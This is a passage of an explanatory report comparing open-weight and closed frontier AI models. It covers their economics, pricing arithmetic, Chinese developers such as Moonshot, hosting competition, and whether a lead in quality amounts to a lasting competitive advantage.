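# Open-weight and proprietary frontier AI models: competitive advantage, Chinese developers and safety

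## What open-weight and closed models are, and what a lasting advantage would be

Frontier AI models are the most capable models released at a given date. Some developers publish the finished model as files that anyone may download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models. Others keep the files private and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with GPT. As of December 2026, the strongest models come from US companies that sell them only as a service, and the strongest downloadable model is Chinese.

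### What a user of each kind gets

A language model reads text and writes text one token at a time. A token is about a word or less. The model's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts on many examples until the model predicts and answers well. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can also alter it by training it further on examples they choose.

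Customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They send text to the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software make requests) and pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A faster mode costs twice as much.

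The price also covers safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic sells one underlying model both as Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, for which organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply. For corporate buyers, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists security audits, compliance with US health-privacy law and an undertaking not to retain data among the things that closed vendors package by default. But the customer depends on the vendor and on the vendor's government. Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models under government directives (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

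Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a copy that the developer cannot switch off, but has to pay for the hardware to run it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights and runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kimi K3, at its published size, would not fit in the combined memory of those two computers. A user without such machines can rent the model from a hosting company, and Meta named seven on the day of release. The downloaded files do not include the filters, monitoring and account bans that a developer applies on its own servers.

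Open-weight models appeal to customers because they offer control. When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo, it wrote that customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. The difficulties are mostly practical. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked about 1,400 developers what hindered them, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said that the models did not perform well enough.

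### Open weights and open source

Most of these models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight release as one that contains the trained weights, and an open-source release as one that adds the training data and code, so that others can replicate and study the model as well as run it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Some developers do release more. A public consortium in Switzerland published the weights, data and training code of a national model, and the research institute Ai2 does the same with its OLMo series. The chipmaker Nvidia releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all.

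Even a single company can use the terms inconsistently. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials, but the K3 press release quoted by Fortune (2026) called the model an "open-source coding model".

Licences also vary. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other Chinese developers, release many of their models under standard permissive licences, which let anyone use, modify and sell the model. Moonshot's licence for K3 is more restrictive. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue passes $20 million over any twelve months. Muse Spark Open has a similar threshold for hosting services, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, requires a security review of very large users of GLM-5.3. Lambert says many of these conditions are untested in court.

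For competition, the missing data matters more than the label. A rival that downloads K3 has a working product the same day, but the developer keeps most of the know-how needed to build its successor. Rivals can partly get around this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs only the outputs, so it also works on closed models.

### The cost of building and the cost of each use

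Developers pay for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a model is a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many people use it. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers, costs money every time.

Suppose a developer spends F to build a model, sells tokens at a price of p per million, and pays c per million to produce them. It recovers F after selling F/(p − c) million tokens. With invented figures of $1 billion for F, $10 for p and $4 for c, that is about 167 trillion tokens. If competitors push the price down to $5, the developer has to sell six times as many. A hosting company that has downloaded another developer's weights has no F to recover, so it makes money at any price above c.

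Hosts mostly did not undercut Moonshot on K3, at least at first, although one would expect them to undercut the developer of an open model. Willison found seven providers offering it on the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The larger hosts may owe Moonshot a share under the licence, or a model of that size may cost nearly that much to run, but the prices alone are not enough to tell.

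Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so when comparing prices it is better to compare the cost of a finished task. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo averaged $1.41 per task and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro $1.58. Developers also have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, because each model soon needs a replacement, though not always a wholly new one. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with much more later-stage training.

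### The developers and how they earn

Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money by selling access to closed models. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Patience also reports that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Google, the other leading closed developer, can support its Gemini models with its advertising and cloud computing businesses. It can earn money even when a competitor's model does the work, because its new agent for office tasks chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job.

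Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, and Alibaba with its Qwen models. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access to the same models it gives away, starting shortly before it releases the weights. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026, and its weights followed on 4 November. In the summer, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its compute, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once K3's weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away.

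The US companies that publish weights tend to earn their money elsewhere. Amazon rents out computers, so a customer who runs its Ergo model in Amazon's cloud still pays Amazon. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with its own inference chip. Nvidia sells the chips on which most models run. Meta, which relies on advertising, is unusual. It publishes Muse Spark Open but keeps its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and Patience judges that it makes no money directly from either.

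"Open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies, because OpenAI and Google have both published the weights of some models while selling access to stronger ones.

### The main releases since 2023

The current contest between open-weight and closed models began in February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA model to researchers. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat against freely available models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. OpenAI answered in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

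Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 and was then the largest open-weight language model available. Fortune noted that it arrived as businesses were increasingly questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable US open-weight model to date. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November, and those of Amazon's Ergo on 1 December.

Two days later, Raschka (2026) compared models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, and Ergo was the best American open-weight model with 323. K3.1 Pro's lag on this index was 64 days, where lag means the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open or Chinese model reaching it.

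Other measures put different models first. The website Arena asks users to vote between anonymous answers, and its ranking for 16 to 22 November had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model was K3, in 22nd place, seven places above its successor. These votes measure which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. In late October, before Fable 5.2 came out, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Which closed model is best therefore depends on the test and the week, but a closed model came first on all three measures.

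### What would count as a lasting advantage

Investors call a lasting advantage a moat. In this report, a moat is an advantage that lets a firm keep prices above cost for years because rivals cannot copy it. Arguments about AI companies often fail to distinguish between being ahead now, earning more because of it, and staying ahead. A firm can be ahead now without earning more from its lead or keeping it.

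A current lead means having better test scores on a given date, and it can end quickly. Meta's claim to the most capable US open-weight model lasted 47 days, until Ergo displaced it.

It is harder to show that a developer earns more because of its lead. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers pay a great deal for its models, but they may be paying for reliability, safeguards or out of habit as well as for quality. A price cut is ambiguous too. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than its predecessor, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens. Anthropic may have cut the price because it found a cheaper way to run the model, or because rivals were cheaper.

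High revenue also doesn't mean that a developer is profitable. Anthropic gave investors an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, while its draft prospectus reportedly showed a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year. Patience notes that most of that loss comes from how the company accounts for its financing agreements. The "cost" in the definition of a moat has to include training, because a developer that charges well above the cost of inference may only be recovering what it spent on building the model.

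Staying ahead means leading through one generation of models after another. A developer could do that and still have no moat if buyers were content with the second-best model at a lower price, while a developer without the best model could have a moat if its customers found it too troublesome to leave. A moat could also survive rivals matching every release within months. If they cannot match the compute or skill that produces the next model, the developer may always have something better to sell. DeepSeek's R1 and Ergo are less than two years apart, which is a short record for judging an advantage that is supposed to last for years.

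The remaining questions are whether a better model gives its developer a lasting advantage, and how competition affects developers' safety practices. Those practices include publishing safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. The two questions are linked because a lead gives a developer income to pay for researchers and their compute, and time for safety work. A developer that is ahead can hold a model back for another month of testing while its customers still have nothing better to switch to.

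## The view that models are becoming a commodity

A commodity is a product that is much the same whoever supplies it, such as oil or copper, so buyers choose by price. Many investors and commentators expect AI models to become one. They think a developer with the best model can charge extra for a few months at most, and that the lasting profits in AI will go to companies that sell something alongside the model. The best-known early statement of this view is the Google memo that leaked in 2023. Nicolas (2026), who disagrees with critics of the AI developers' valuations, writes in *The moat is moot* that they still rely on the memo more than on anything else.

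### The Google memo

Fortune (2023) reported that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated the memo inside the company in early April 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it a month later in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), noting that the firm disagreed with it.

Sernau wrote a few weeks after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. Hobbyists soon ran the model on very cheap computers, and university groups began to improve it. Their most important tool was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a far smaller set of numbers to adjust a model's weights instead of retraining all of them. An update to a popular model cost about $100 and took less than a day, and people could stack updates. Sernau concluded that many cheap improvements to small models would overtake a few expensive training runs on large ones. He also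 thought people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

Sernau was right that the technology would spread. He argued that Google could not keep its methods secret while its researchers kept leaving for other companies, and by 2026 developers in both China and the US had published models close to the frontier. Cheap adaptation also spread, and people have made more than 180,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Sernau also urged Google to publish the weights of some small models, which it later did with its Gemma series.

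Sernau was wrong about size. He thought giant models were slowing Google down and wanted more attention for models with fewer than 20 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 140 times that many, and it came from a well-funded company rather than from people working on laptops. One part of his reasoning still holds at this scale. He warned that retraining from scratch throws away all the improvements made since the last run, and Moonshot avoided that waste by building K3.1 Pro on K3.

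Contrary to Sernau's prediction, open models have not eclipsed OpenAI, and the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show that people pay for restricted models. A defender of the memo can reply that the prediction is still untested because no free model has quite matched the best closed ones. But Sernau already called the gap slight in 2023, on thin evidence. In one comparison he cited, users preferred Koala, a small Berkeley model, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. In another, GPT-4 was the judge, a method he himself called suspect. Tests like these measure how good a short answer looks, and a model can do well on them and still fail at long tasks.

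Sernau named Meta as the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its model for free and Meta could use their improvements in its own products. But by 2026 most of the leading open-weight developers were Chinese, so owning the model that everyone else builds on had not given Meta much protection from competitors either.

### The argument since Kimi K3

The 2026 version of the argument concerns large companies with large models. Investors had valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each. Vox's *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) attributes these valuations to the potentially vast market for the technology and the belief that the cost of building a frontier model would keep competitors out.

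The second reason matters more than it did for earlier technology companies. Facebook could add a user at almost no cost, and people stayed because their friends were there. An AI developer pays for every answer and has to keep building new models to hold its customers. Investors could accept these costs as long as few other companies could afford them. Within about two months in the summer of 2026, however, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba each presented a model that came close to the US frontier at a much lower price. If high costs don't keep competitors out, they only reduce developers' profits. AI could still be enormously valuable, but competition would pass most of that value on to users.

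The Chinese commentator 心怡 (2026) argues in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("The greater the capital spending, the shorter the lead") that competitors can follow quickly because the industry has almost no secrets. Developers use architectures from public papers and describe their training methods in technical reports. Researchers move between companies, anyone can buy compute at a listed price, and a rival can train on a model's outputs. 心怡 also compares AI models to crude oil, noting that a company can't charge ten times as much for crude that is 3% purer. The claim about compute is the weakest part of the argument, because US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers.

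Closed developers also put this pressure on each other. According to 心怡, first place in the Arena ranking changed hands 21 times in 39 months, and no open model had yet overtaken the closed ones, so the closed developers must mostly have been displacing each other. In June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched the performance of OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. 心怡 treats this as proof that pricing power disappears as soon as a rival catches up. OpenAI may also have found a cheaper way to run the model, but Google's price very likely contributed to the cut.

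If the argument is right, a developer has only a short time to earn back what it spent. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison quoted in June 2026, says that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. Ball was objecting to government limits on releases, which use up part of that time. The business school IMD judges that a capability takes closer to three months than a year to spread from expensive models to cheap ones.

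All of this could happen even if most customers stay with the closed developers. Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

### How an open model limits the price of a closed one

Suppose that a finished task is worth V to a buyer. The closed model succeeds with probability q₁ and costs p₁ per attempt, and the open model succeeds with probability q₂ and costs p₂. On average the buyer gains q₁V − p₁ from using the closed model and q₂V − p₂ from using the open one. The closed model is the better buy only if

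p₁ ≤ p₂ + (q₁ − q₂)V.

A closed developer can charge at most the open model's price plus the extra value its own model delivers. These prices are per finished task, not per token. Thompson (2026) argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that tokens are not a commodity.

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a buyer. The closed model succeeds 90% of the time, and the open one succeeds 80% of the time and costs $0.50. A buyer who uses the open model gains $8 − $0.50, or $7.50, on average. The closed model yields $9 on average before its price, so the buyer will pay at most $1.50 for it. If the open model's success rate rises to 90%, the closed developer can charge at most $0.50.

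In this example, the open model can hold down the closed developer's price without ever making a sale, because the developer knows the buyer could switch. Dubach, in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, likewise notes that open weights put a ceiling on prices even if most users never run a model themselves. A cheaper closed model would have the same effect, but its owner could later raise the price or withdraw it, while published weights stay available.

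The ceiling also depends on what a failure costs. In the example, a failed attempt does no harm. If each failure also caused $20 of damage, perhaps because a faulty program went into use, every extra success would be worth $30 and the ceiling would rise to $3.50. But a buyer who can spot failures at once can try again. The open model then costs $0.50 ÷ 0.8, or about $0.63, per success. The closed model's price would have to be about $0.56 per attempt to match that, so its ten-point lead in quality is worth only six cents. This assumes that a second attempt has the same chance as the first, which is often untrue, since some tasks are beyond the weaker model however often it tries.

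The ceiling also depends on the value of the task. With the original success rates, it is $0.60 for a task worth $1 and $10.50 for a task worth $100. People who see models as a commodity think that most work is closer to the $1 task. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), businesses can leave routine coding, summaries and customer service to cheaper models. One investor predicted in the article that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

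That prediction is less bad for OpenAI and Anthropic than it sounds, because the other 5% of tasks may account for much of the revenue. If 95 out of a hundred tasks were worth $1 each and the other five were worth $100 each, a developer that could charge the full value of every task would earn about 84% of its revenue from the five. In practice, developers don't know what each task is worth to the customer, which is one reason to sell several models at different prices.

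### Many hosts for the same weights

Competition also pushes down the open model's price, because any company with enough hardware can sell access to published weights. If one host charges $0.50 for a task that costs $0.30 to run, another can take its customers by charging $0.45, and the price should eventually fall close to $0.30. In the example, the most the closed model's developer can charge then falls from $1.50 to $1.30, or to $0.30 if the two models are equally good. The developer might then not recover its inference costs, let alone the cost of training.

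DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026, according to Mozilla. But an open-weight developer can't charge much more than other hosts that already have the model's weights, unless the licence gives the developer some control over those hosts.

As with Kimi K3, hosts generally do not seem to undercut each other as much as this reasoning predicts. The fullest evidence comes from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a study by Li, He and colleagues (2026) of hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. They work for QingCheng.AI and used data from its AI Ping service, which sends customers' requests to different hosts. Of the 29 hosts listed there, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Even with so many sellers, the list prices of many models clustered near the developer's own price. Large customers may have negotiated discounts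 that don't appear in list prices.

The hosts differed much more in what customers got for the money. Li and colleagues measured how long a model took to begin its answer, how fast it wrote after that, and how much text each host let it take in at once. They also compared whether each host's API followed the usual technical conventions and reported errors properly. These things varied enough to affect whether an application worked. For example, a law firm with long contracts can't use a host that accepts only short inputs, however cheap it is.

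For this reason Li and colleagues treat each host's version of a model as a separate service. They still cut the cost of running Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, compared with buying from the official source, by choosing among hosts for each request. The same method raised throughput for DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. They did not establish that all the hosts gave equally good answers. Some hosts may store the weights with less numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse.

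Model weights may be a commodity even though hosting is not, but software that picks a host automatically could make hosting more of a commodity too.

Competition can also push prices below the cost of serving the models for a while. In May 2024, several Chinese companies cut their prices within about two weeks. Alibaba cut its prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. 心怡 explains that the large companies could afford this because their models brought customers to their cloud businesses. Start-ups had no such income, and for some of them inference cost more than the large companies were charging. One start-up, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, gave up training very large models in January 2025. The surviving companies later raised their prices. Customers in a commodity market can therefore end up paying more once the weaker sellers have gone, though anyone who holds the published weights could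 still compete with the survivors.

### Where the profit would go

If models become cheap and interchangeable, companies that buy them should benefit first. Alibaba's Qwen is one of 13 models behind Airbnb's customer service agent, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies like these have their own customers and can switch models when a cheaper or better one comes out. Nicolas points out that companies have built enormous businesses on the free protocols behind email and the web.

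Werdmuller (2026), in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, thinks that lasting competitive advantage comes from the services sold to large organisations around the model: contracts, connections to the customer's other systems, and features that make the product convenient at work. He thinks the model itself does little to keep customers, because a programmer can switch an application from one API to another and keep the same prompt.

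Choosing which model handles a request may become a business of its own. Google's office agent already chooses between Gemini and Claude, and Patience argues that whoever makes that choice for a company owns the relationship with that company. Microsoft has released a small model that routes requests among larger models, and has announced an inference chip, Maia 300, for 2027. Patience sees both as ways for Microsoft to reduce the cost of each request and its dependence on OpenAI and Nvidia.

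Cloud and chip companies should gain from cheap models if people respond by using them more, and their public positions fit that interest. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, published an open letter defending open weights, and Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among the first 25 signatories. TechRadar's *China's up to 100x cost advantage is reshaping the AI race* names Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as one of the leaders behind the letter, and its first question about the letter is who makes money from open models. 心怡 also divides the companies by what they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, so they had gone to Washington to warn about Chinese open models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell what models run on. The division is not quite that clear, since OpenAI signed the letter within a day of its publication and Google soon followed.

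Cloud companies could also lose. IEEE Techblog's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* (2026) warns that cheap models could erode the economics of the whole infrastructure business, on which the largest cloud companies have already spent most of their free cash. Closed developers rent some of this infrastructure, and they would be less able to pay for it if their margins collapsed. If a task takes half as much computing, people have to run twice as many tasks to keep the same machines busy. Usage may grow that much, but companies that have already paid for data centres are taking a large risk that it won't.

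The closed developers can respond by moving into the more profitable businesses. According to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, Anthropic mostly sold API access in the summer of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 its own products made up a large part of its business. So Anthropic and OpenAI could do well even if the commodity view is correct, by earning their money as software companies that make their own models.

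### Why developers give weights away, and why some stop

A company can profit from giving something away if people then buy something else from it. This explains fairly well why some developers release open-weight models, although each sells something different.

Alibaba has a cloud business, so a customer who adopts Qwen may rent Alibaba's computers to run it, as Chinese customers did during the price war. Customers who run it elsewhere still make Qwen more familiar to the programmers who choose models for their employers.

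DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have large cloud services. Werdmuller argues that export controls leave Chinese developers with enough chips to train models but too few to meet worldwide demand, and that many foreign customers can't legally send certain data to Chinese servers anyway. Publishing the weights solves both problems, since foreign hosts supply the chips and keep the data off Chinese servers. The model reaches customers the developer mostly could not have served itself, so the developer loses few sales. Moonshot's licence also entitles it to negotiate with the larger hosts.

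DeepSeek's benefit from releasing its models is less obvious, because its permissive licences require nothing from those who host them. The company grew out of a hedge fund and has faced less pressure than most start-ups to earn money quickly. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Chinese AI companies were accepting lower margins to gain market share and make their models a de facto standard. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, sees a larger benefit in becoming the base on which other countries build, and says this benefit compounds if a developer holds that position long enough. Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests that keeping the position is the difficult part. Dubach mentions the simpler possibility that Chinese developers publish good models because these bring them users and prestige.

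Meta is an advertising company, so it gains when the AI it uses gets cheaper and loses little when other companies' models do. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later it published the weights of the weaker Muse Spark Open. By the formula above, this limits what Meta can charge for Muse Wonder, because buyers can compare it with the free model. Patience expects the open model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs. Releasing the weights would be foolish for a company that depended on model sales, but Meta has no cloud business and no sales force for large companies, so it had few such sales to lose.

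Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, although it used to publish its best Llama models. Alibaba has also held back some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, which it offered only as a service. The most likely explanation is that developers give up more by publishing a model when the model is better. Few people would pay for a model that trails the frontier by a year, so its developer loses little by publishing it. Publishing a frontier model could mean giving up substantial revenue, and it would also help competitors.

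If that is the reason, these companies think a better model is worth something, even if only for a short time, and so do not fully believe that models are a commodity. Moonshot's practice also fits this reading. It sold access to K3.1 Pro shortly before publishing the weights, which gave it a brief monopoly and then the benefits of an open release.

### Whether open models reach production

The commodity view predicts that buyers will switch to an open model when it is cheaper and nearly as good. Mozilla and SlashData's 2026 survey of developers gives some idea of whether they do. Of the developers surveyed, 79% use open models, 71% use closed models, and half use both. But open models reach production, meaning use in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

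Mozilla blames tooling, and most of the difficulties developers reported do concern operating a model. Besides maintenance, developers reported trouble with deployment, hosting or scaling (23%), a lack of specialised support (22%) and difficulty connecting the model to their existing systems (18%). But the two most common complaints, about computing costs and about security or compliance, are not quite tooling problems.

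The developers who gave up on open models provide better evidence for Mozilla's explanation. They complained about operations more often than those who stayed, and about cost and compliance at about the same rate. The production gap for open models also persists at large companies, which Mozilla takes to mean that money is not the main obstacle. Mozilla campaigns for open software and would presumably prefer a problem that better software can fix, but it also published a result unfavorable to open models.

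The gap may have other causes. Developers use open models for slightly more purposes than closed ones, 5.1 against 4.6 on average, and may try free models that they never meant to put into a product. Those who thought open models were too weak may never have tried them, in which case the survey's 17% for poor performance is too low. Comparing similar open and closed projects by the same developers would be more informative than comparing the overall rates.

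Still, suppose Mozilla is right. The trouble of operating an open model then belongs in the price formula as an extra cost, s, per task:

p₁ ≤ p₂ + s + (q₁ − q₂)V.

If s is $1 in the earlier example, the closed developer can charge $2.50 instead of $1.50. It can still charge $1.50 after the open model catches up in quality. Ease of use is therefore worth as much to this developer as its ten-point lead in success rate.

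Convenience is an advantage outside the model, but it's probably not a moat for the closed developers, because other companies can sell it too. A cloud company can host open weights, maintain them, pass security audits and answer support calls, and Amazon already has a cloud and an open model to run on it. If several companies do this well, the closed developers' advantage will shrink, and competition will keep any of these companies from charging much for the service. The survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether this has begun.

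Customers' habits and past effort may be a longer-lasting barrier to switching. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older open models after newer versions came out, possibly because they had already tested the old ones and adjusted their prompts to them, though the researchers caution that their data cannot prove this. If this explanation is right, switching is harder than Werdmuller supposes, and the same effect would protect closed models that companies already use in their daily work. But it would also protect open models that companies have adopted, and it would do little to help a developer win new customers. On the present evidence, the difficulty of running open models looks more likely to delay their adoption than to give closed models lasting protection.

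## The view that a lead in quality keeps paying

Some analysts accept that rivals match every new model within months but still expect the leading developers to prosper. They think a developer can earn enough from a few months with the best model to pay for its next lead and so stay ahead. Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, set out much of this case in July 2026, four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He thought the alarm over K3 was overblown, at least economically.

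### The cost of a correct answer

Thompson starts by pointing out that a company using free weights avoids the cost of research but still has to pay for inference, which costs more as sales grow. If inference costs 50 cents for each dollar of revenue, a company with $100 million of sales spends $50 million on it, even if it downloaded the model for free.

Thompson cares about the cost of a correct answer. Most models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too, so a model with a lower price per token isn't necessarily cheaper to use. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time.

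A task in which Sol reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.10, made up of $0.50 for input and $0.60 for output. K3 would do the same task for $0.60 if it used the same number of tokens, but the saving would disappear if it needed 83% more of both kinds. On output alone, K3 can use twice as many tokens as Sol before it costs more.

Thompson had only reports that K3 used significantly more tokens than Sol, but later measurements support him. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models on its index of tests at K3's launch, K3 cost $0.94 per task and Sol $1.04, so most of K3's discount had already disappeared. By September, OpenAI had cut Sol's price to $4 and $20, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Its *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives both models a score of 44, with Sol on its second-highest reasoning setting. K3 generated 48,000 output tokens per task and cost $2.00,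 while Sol generated 20,000 and cost $1.18. Using 2.4 times as many output tokens would cancel K3's price advantage on output even at Sol's original price. K3 was also slower at generating tokens, so a customer would have waited about four times as long.

Part of the reason is that K3 launched with only one reasoning setting, "max". Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle and paid 25 cents for 16,658 output tokens, of which 13,241 were reasoning. A low setting came later, but K3 still scored only 30 on it at $1.15 per task, while Sol scored 34 at $0.26 on its own low setting.

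K3 suits Thompson's argument, though, because it was the most expensive model any Chinese developer had released. DeepSeek's open V4 Flash scored 50 on an earlier version of the index for about three cents a task, and Willison noted that the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3. Buyers can also train an open model for their own work. Tunguz, an investor, cites a test by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. After extra training, Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 completed 15 of 100 legal tasks for $84, or $5.60 per completed task, while Anthropic's Opus completed 14 for $954, or $68 per completed task. Harvey chose the tasks and did the training, so the result may not carry over to other work. Still, Thompson's measure seems to be the right one, and the cheap open models do better on it wherever they can do the job.

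### Profit from a commodity

Thompson agrees that AI's answers are becoming a commodity for many tasks. Several companies' models can already build a simple database application, for instance. But he argues that a commodity market still rewards the supplier with the lowest costs.

In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The price settles at about $20 because buyers need some of the most expensive supplier's output. The cheapest supplier earns $100, the middle one $50, and the most expensive one nothing. If the most expensive supplier has research costs or debts to pay, it goes bankrupt.

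Thompson thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the lowest costs. They reach each level of capability months before anyone else and spend those months making it cheaper to serve, partly by using their best models. By the time a rival reaches the same level, the leader can sell that capability for less. The leaders would then also win the market for older capabilities, which he calls "the frontier minus n-months".

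Google's return to the frontier fits this account. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September but used 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Google launched it at half price, which made it cheaper than Astra, but at full price it would have cost $3.98 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models offered most of the best combinations of score and cost per task.

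All of these figures are prices, however. Developers don't publish what it costs them to serve a model, and Thompson doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run but offers no estimate. He also believes that a shortage of compute lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they otherwise could. If he is right, some of their margin comes from that shortage and would shrink as new data centres open, even if their models stayed ahead. Thompson expects growing volume to make up for the lower prices.

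### Why small gaps matter on long tasks

A small difference in quality can matter a great deal when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps by itself. If one wrong step ruins the job and the model gets each step right with probability r, it completes an n-step job with probability rⁿ. The table compares models that get 99% and 97% of steps right.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step | Gap in points |
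|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 17 |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 32 |
| 300 | 5% | 0% | 5 |

Few customers would notice the difference on a single step, but over a hundred steps the better model succeeds more than seven times as often. It can manage 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half, compared with 23 for the weaker model. Under the price formula for open and closed models, the better model is worth up to $2 more per attempt on a one-step task worth $100, and up to $39 more on a fifty-step task of the same value. This price advantage shrinks again on very long tasks because both models nearly always fail.

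Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes. If both models corrected four out of five errors, their success rates on a hundred steps would be 82% and 55%. The better model would then succeed only one and a half times as often as the other, but the gap would still be 27 percentage points, so a buyer should pay nearly as much extra for it as before.

This arithmetic explains how a leader could keep charging more while its older abilities become commodities. As rivals learn to do ten-step tasks reliably, the leader sells fifty-step ones. But a model with a lower overall score is not always worse at long tasks. K3 at its launch ranked second on Artificial Analysis' private test of long office projects, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ahead of Sol, which had a higher overall score than K3.

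### A lead as a wasting asset

A lead in quality is a wasting asset, meaning that it loses value as time passes, so its value depends on how long it lasts. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $3 billion more than it needs to keep level with its rivals, and this buys a four-month lead that earns an extra $1 billion a month. The developer earns $4 billion from the lead, a gain of $1 billion. If rivals catch up in two months, it earns only $2 billion and loses $1 billion. It breaks even if the lead lasts three months.

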